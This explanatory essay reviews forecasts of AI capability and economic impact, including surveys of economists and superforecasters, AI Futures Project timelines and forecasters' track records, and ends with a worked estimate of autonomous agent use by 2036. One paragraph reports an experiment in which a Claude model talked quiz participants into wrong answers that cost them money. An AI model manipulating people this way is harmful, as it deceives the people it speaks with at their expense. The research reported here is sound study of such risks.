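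Wording can affect forecasts even when researchers are asked for a date. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date by which AI would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task was 2047. When asked instead about automating every occupation, respondents gave a median date of 2116. An occupation is arguably a set of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents hadn't settled on a view.

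### What economists expect if AI becomes very capable

Karger and colleagues used shorter versions of the same three scenarios in a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, but asked for probabilities. They also asked what would happen to the American economy in each scenario, which separates beliefs about AI from beliefs about its economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Only about 3% of the experts they invited completed the survey, which took eight hours on average, so the respondents may be unusually interested in the subject.

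The table shows the economists' answers. Probabilities are averages and the other figures are medians. The forecast for 2030 comes first, followed by the one for 2050.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 39% | 47% | 14% | |
| Yearly growth in output per hour worked | 2.0%, 2.0% | 2.5%, 3.0% | 3.2%, 4.0% | 2.0%, 2.5% |
| Unemployment | 5%, 5% | 5%, 6% | 6%, 6% | 5%, 5% |
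| Working hours assisted by AI | 8%, 25% | 13%, 45% | 24%, 62% | 10%, 40% |
| Labour's share of output | 55%, 52% | 54%, 50% | 52%, 45% | 54%, 50% |

Economists expected the economy to grow by 2.5% a year overall. If AI progress is rapid, they expected 3.3% a year to 2030 and 3.5% around 2050. Over ten years, growth of 2.5% a year makes the economy 28% larger, while 3.4%, the midpoint of the two rapid-scenario rates, makes it 40% larger. AI specialists forecast somewhat faster growth in the rapid scenario, at 5.3% around 2050. In the economists' rapid scenario, total factor productivity would grow by 2.5% a year around 2050. That is about two and a half times the recent rate but still below the lowest economic threshold for transformative AI.

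The effect on employment would appear mainly as people leaving the labour force, because official unemployment counts only those looking for work. Economists expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62% to 61.5% by 2030 in the slow scenario and to 59.3% in the rapid one. The gap between the two scenarios is about 6 million people in a population of 270 million adults. In the rapid scenario, they expected the share to fall to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall to AI, or about 10 million jobs, and the rest mostly to ageing.

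These effects are mild for a world in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. To explain them, economists most often pointed to the slow spread of electricity, cars and personal computers. But they were very uncertain. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' distributions for growth around 2050 in the rapid scenario, the result showed a 10% chance of growth of at least 8.4%.

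The economist Tom Cunningham argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how good AI will become. Karger and colleagues instead find that economists' long-run forecasts differ mostly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy. If so, better AI models alone won't settle the argument. But some respondents may have answered the rapid scenario with a milder one in mind, since it is hard to imagine an economy with superhuman researchers and plumbers and estimate its growth rate precisely.

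The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports somewhat higher numbers from a later round of the expert panel, in June and July 2026. If progress is rapid, the median expert expects rich economies to grow by 5% in 2050 and sees a one-in-ten chance of at least 10% growth. The panel's one-in-three chance of an effect as large as the Industrial Revolution is hard to reconcile with such modest growth, unless many panellists think AI could change history without adding much to economic output.

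### Forecasts of who will gain

In the economists' rapid scenario, the richest tenth of American households would own 80% of all wealth by 2050, up from 71% in 2023. Wealth was last that concentrated in the 1930s. But the median household would earn about $100,000 a year after inflation, compared with $92,000 if progress were slow. The AI specialists were gloomier. They expected labour's share to fall to 40% and median income to reach only $95,000.

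The forecasts for labour's share may already be too high. Economists expected it to fall from 55.5% to 54.3% by 2030, but a similar official measure was at 53.7% in early 2026. The two measures may not be identical, however, and the 53.7% figure covers a single quarter, which may not be representative.

The expert panel also forecast an extreme case in which a few people command a great deal of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late-2025 question about when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. The median expert gave this a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2032, and the median superforecaster by the end of 2033. Such companies would be strong evidence that agents can replace most of a workforce, but a few of them might not have much effect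 on how the rest of the economy works.

Users may gain a good deal too. In the June and July round, the median expert thought American chatbot users would want an average of about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, and $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. A minority of heavy users accounts for much of that average, so it doesn't describe a typical user.

### Forecasts from people who watch the laboratories

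The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects much faster change. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), dated 10 November, forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Previously, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the author with the earliest forecast, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

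The update relies largely on METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research, and the wide range of that estimate makes the update uncertain too. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default rather than a possibility.

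The group's dates have moved a lot. The original scenario had AI take over all programming at the leading company early in 2027. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, an article by 一色 in the Japanese trade press, reports that a new model in December 2025 gave May 2031 for that step and July 2034 for superintelligence. Kokotajlo's median for automated programming was late 2029 at the time and mid-2028 by April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Revising forecasts in response to evidence is sensible, but forecasts that move by years within months can't be precise to the year.

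The British Government Office for Science's five scenarios for 2030 follow three paths and have no probabilities attached. AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks in two scenarios, matches most people at most tasks in another two, and surpasses experts at virtually all tasks in the fifth. The number of scenarios on each path doesn't indicate how likely that path is, although the 40%, 40% and 20% split happens to be close to the economists' probabilities. For the original set, experts voted for the combinations they found most diverse and informative. The scenarios also leave out any response by the British government, because the office wants officials to test their own policies against them.

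### How well earlier forecasts have done

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how well AI would do on tests. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups were about equally accurate on these and that both underestimated AI progress. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not biased towards caution about technology in general. The superforecasters did worse on AI than the experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%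 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

The newer panel has made similar mistakes. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, although this meant solving only five of 15 problems. In the spring of 2026 the median expert expected the best time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR credited Claude Mythos Preview with 3 hours and 6 minutes.

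The same experts gave a 50% chance that this horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. If METR's trend has held, the best public models were at about seven hours in November 2026 and would reach eight within a month at the current pace. The comparison is approximate because METR has changed its tasks since the survey, but the experts' forecast seems likely to be several years too late.

The panel's clearest miss concerns the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Between August and September 2025, the panel estimated the probability that AI would solve one or substantially help solve one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert estimates of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% for 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Sceptics argued that these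 problems needed deep new concepts and that mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years.

The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was proved with AI in November 2026. The panel's question may take longer to settle, because the Clay institute has to report a solution and a majority of five mathematicians has to agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it. An event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so this miss alone would be weak evidence of bias. Several misses in the same direction are much better evidence.

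Forecasters do better over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median predictions for 2025 with the results. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, forecasters expected 40% and the best model scored 40.7%. On simple computer tasks, they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. Their prediction for a test of hacking skills was 20 percentage points too low.

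Forecasts of everyday use don't show the same bias. The panel's median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster said 8%. There were about 13.6 million such trips a day in 2024, so Waymo's half a million rides a week are roughly 0.5% of the total. To reach 20%, driverless rides would have to double about every eight months, but Waymo's have recently taken about 19 months to double. The experts' forecast looks much too high, even allowing for rides from other companies.

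People who expected very fast progress have mixed records too. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, and a preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. In 2021, Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario for the years to 2026. He foresaw the spread of chatbots and assistants well, but he also imagined AI-driven propaganda and censorship dividing the internet into separate ideological territories, which has happened much less than he imagined.

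On the other side of the debate, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Their forecasting prediction still stood in February 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute published superforecasters' views on when AI would beat them on its benchmark, ForecastBench. Good Judgment, a superforecasting company, complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute made the superforecasters sound too bullish about AI. Models have improved since then, and the forecasting prediction could fail soon.

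The evidence against their persuasion prediction is stronger. In a 2025 experiment, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people for correct answers in a quiz while either another person or a Claude model tried to influence them. The model was better than paid human persuaders at talking participants into wrong answers, which cost the participants money. The stakes were small and the human persuaders weren't trained, so the experiment doesn't quite refute the prediction.

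Together, these records suggest raising most experts' forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but give little reason to raise forecasts of how fast people will adopt it.

### A worked forecast for 2036

The agent forecast needs a definition before anyone can put a number on it. Suppose it comes true if, in 2036, agents do at least a quarter of the office work that Americans did in 2026, in most industries and without a person checking each step. Call this wide autonomous use. Suppose also that "very capable AI" means a system that can do nearly all remote work as well as a good professional, for no more than a professional costs. The chance of wide autonomous use then depends on three numbers:

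chance of wide use = (chance of very capable AI by the end of 2030 × chance of wide use if it arrives) + (chance that it doesn't arrive × chance of wide use anyway)

No survey supplies all three, so the inputs below are judgments informed by the forecasts.

- **Very capable AI by 2030: 40%.** The economists' 14% for the rapid scenario suggests a low value of about 15%, although that scenario also demands excellent robots. The AI Futures Project's views imply something like 85%. The middle value is well above the economists' because forecasters have so often underestimated AI.
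- **Wide use if it arrives: 60%.** Even in the rapid scenario, economists expect AI to assist with only about 35% of working hours in 2036, reading along a straight line between their forecasts for 2030 and 2050. That suggests a low value of 30%. Someone who thinks firms can simply hire agents as they hire people might say 90%.
- **Wide use anyway: 15%.** Agents could spread widely while still needing help with the hardest work, or very capable AI could arrive in the early 2030s. A reasonable range is 5 to 30%.

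The middle values give 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.33, or a 33% chance of wide autonomous use. Of that, 24 percentage points come from the case where very capable AI arrives by 2030 and 9 from the case where it doesn't. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the other two at their middle values.

| Input changed | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very capable AI by 2030 | 15% | 22% | 85% | 53% |
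| Wide use if it arrives | 30% | 21% | 90% | 45% |
| Wide use anyway | 5% | 27% | 30% | 42% |

The chance of very capable AI changes the answer most, by 31 percentage points, mainly because forecasters disagree about it so much. The size of the effect depends on what a person believes about diffusion. Raising the chance of very capable AI from 15% to 85% would move someone's answer from 9% to only 26% if they hold the low values for both kinds of wide use, but from 39% to 81% if they hold both high values. This helps explain why the same news about a model can seem decisive to one person and almost irrelevant to another.

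Firms would have nine years to reorganise before 2036 if AI arrives in 2027, but about five if it arrives at the end of 2030. Anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's 2027 date should therefore also raise the 60%.

With the middle values, the forecast would rise to 60% if very capable AI existed at the end of 2030 and fall to 15% if it didn't. Even the 60% forecast would leave a 40% chance that firms had excellent agents available for more than five years and still gave them less than a quarter of the work.
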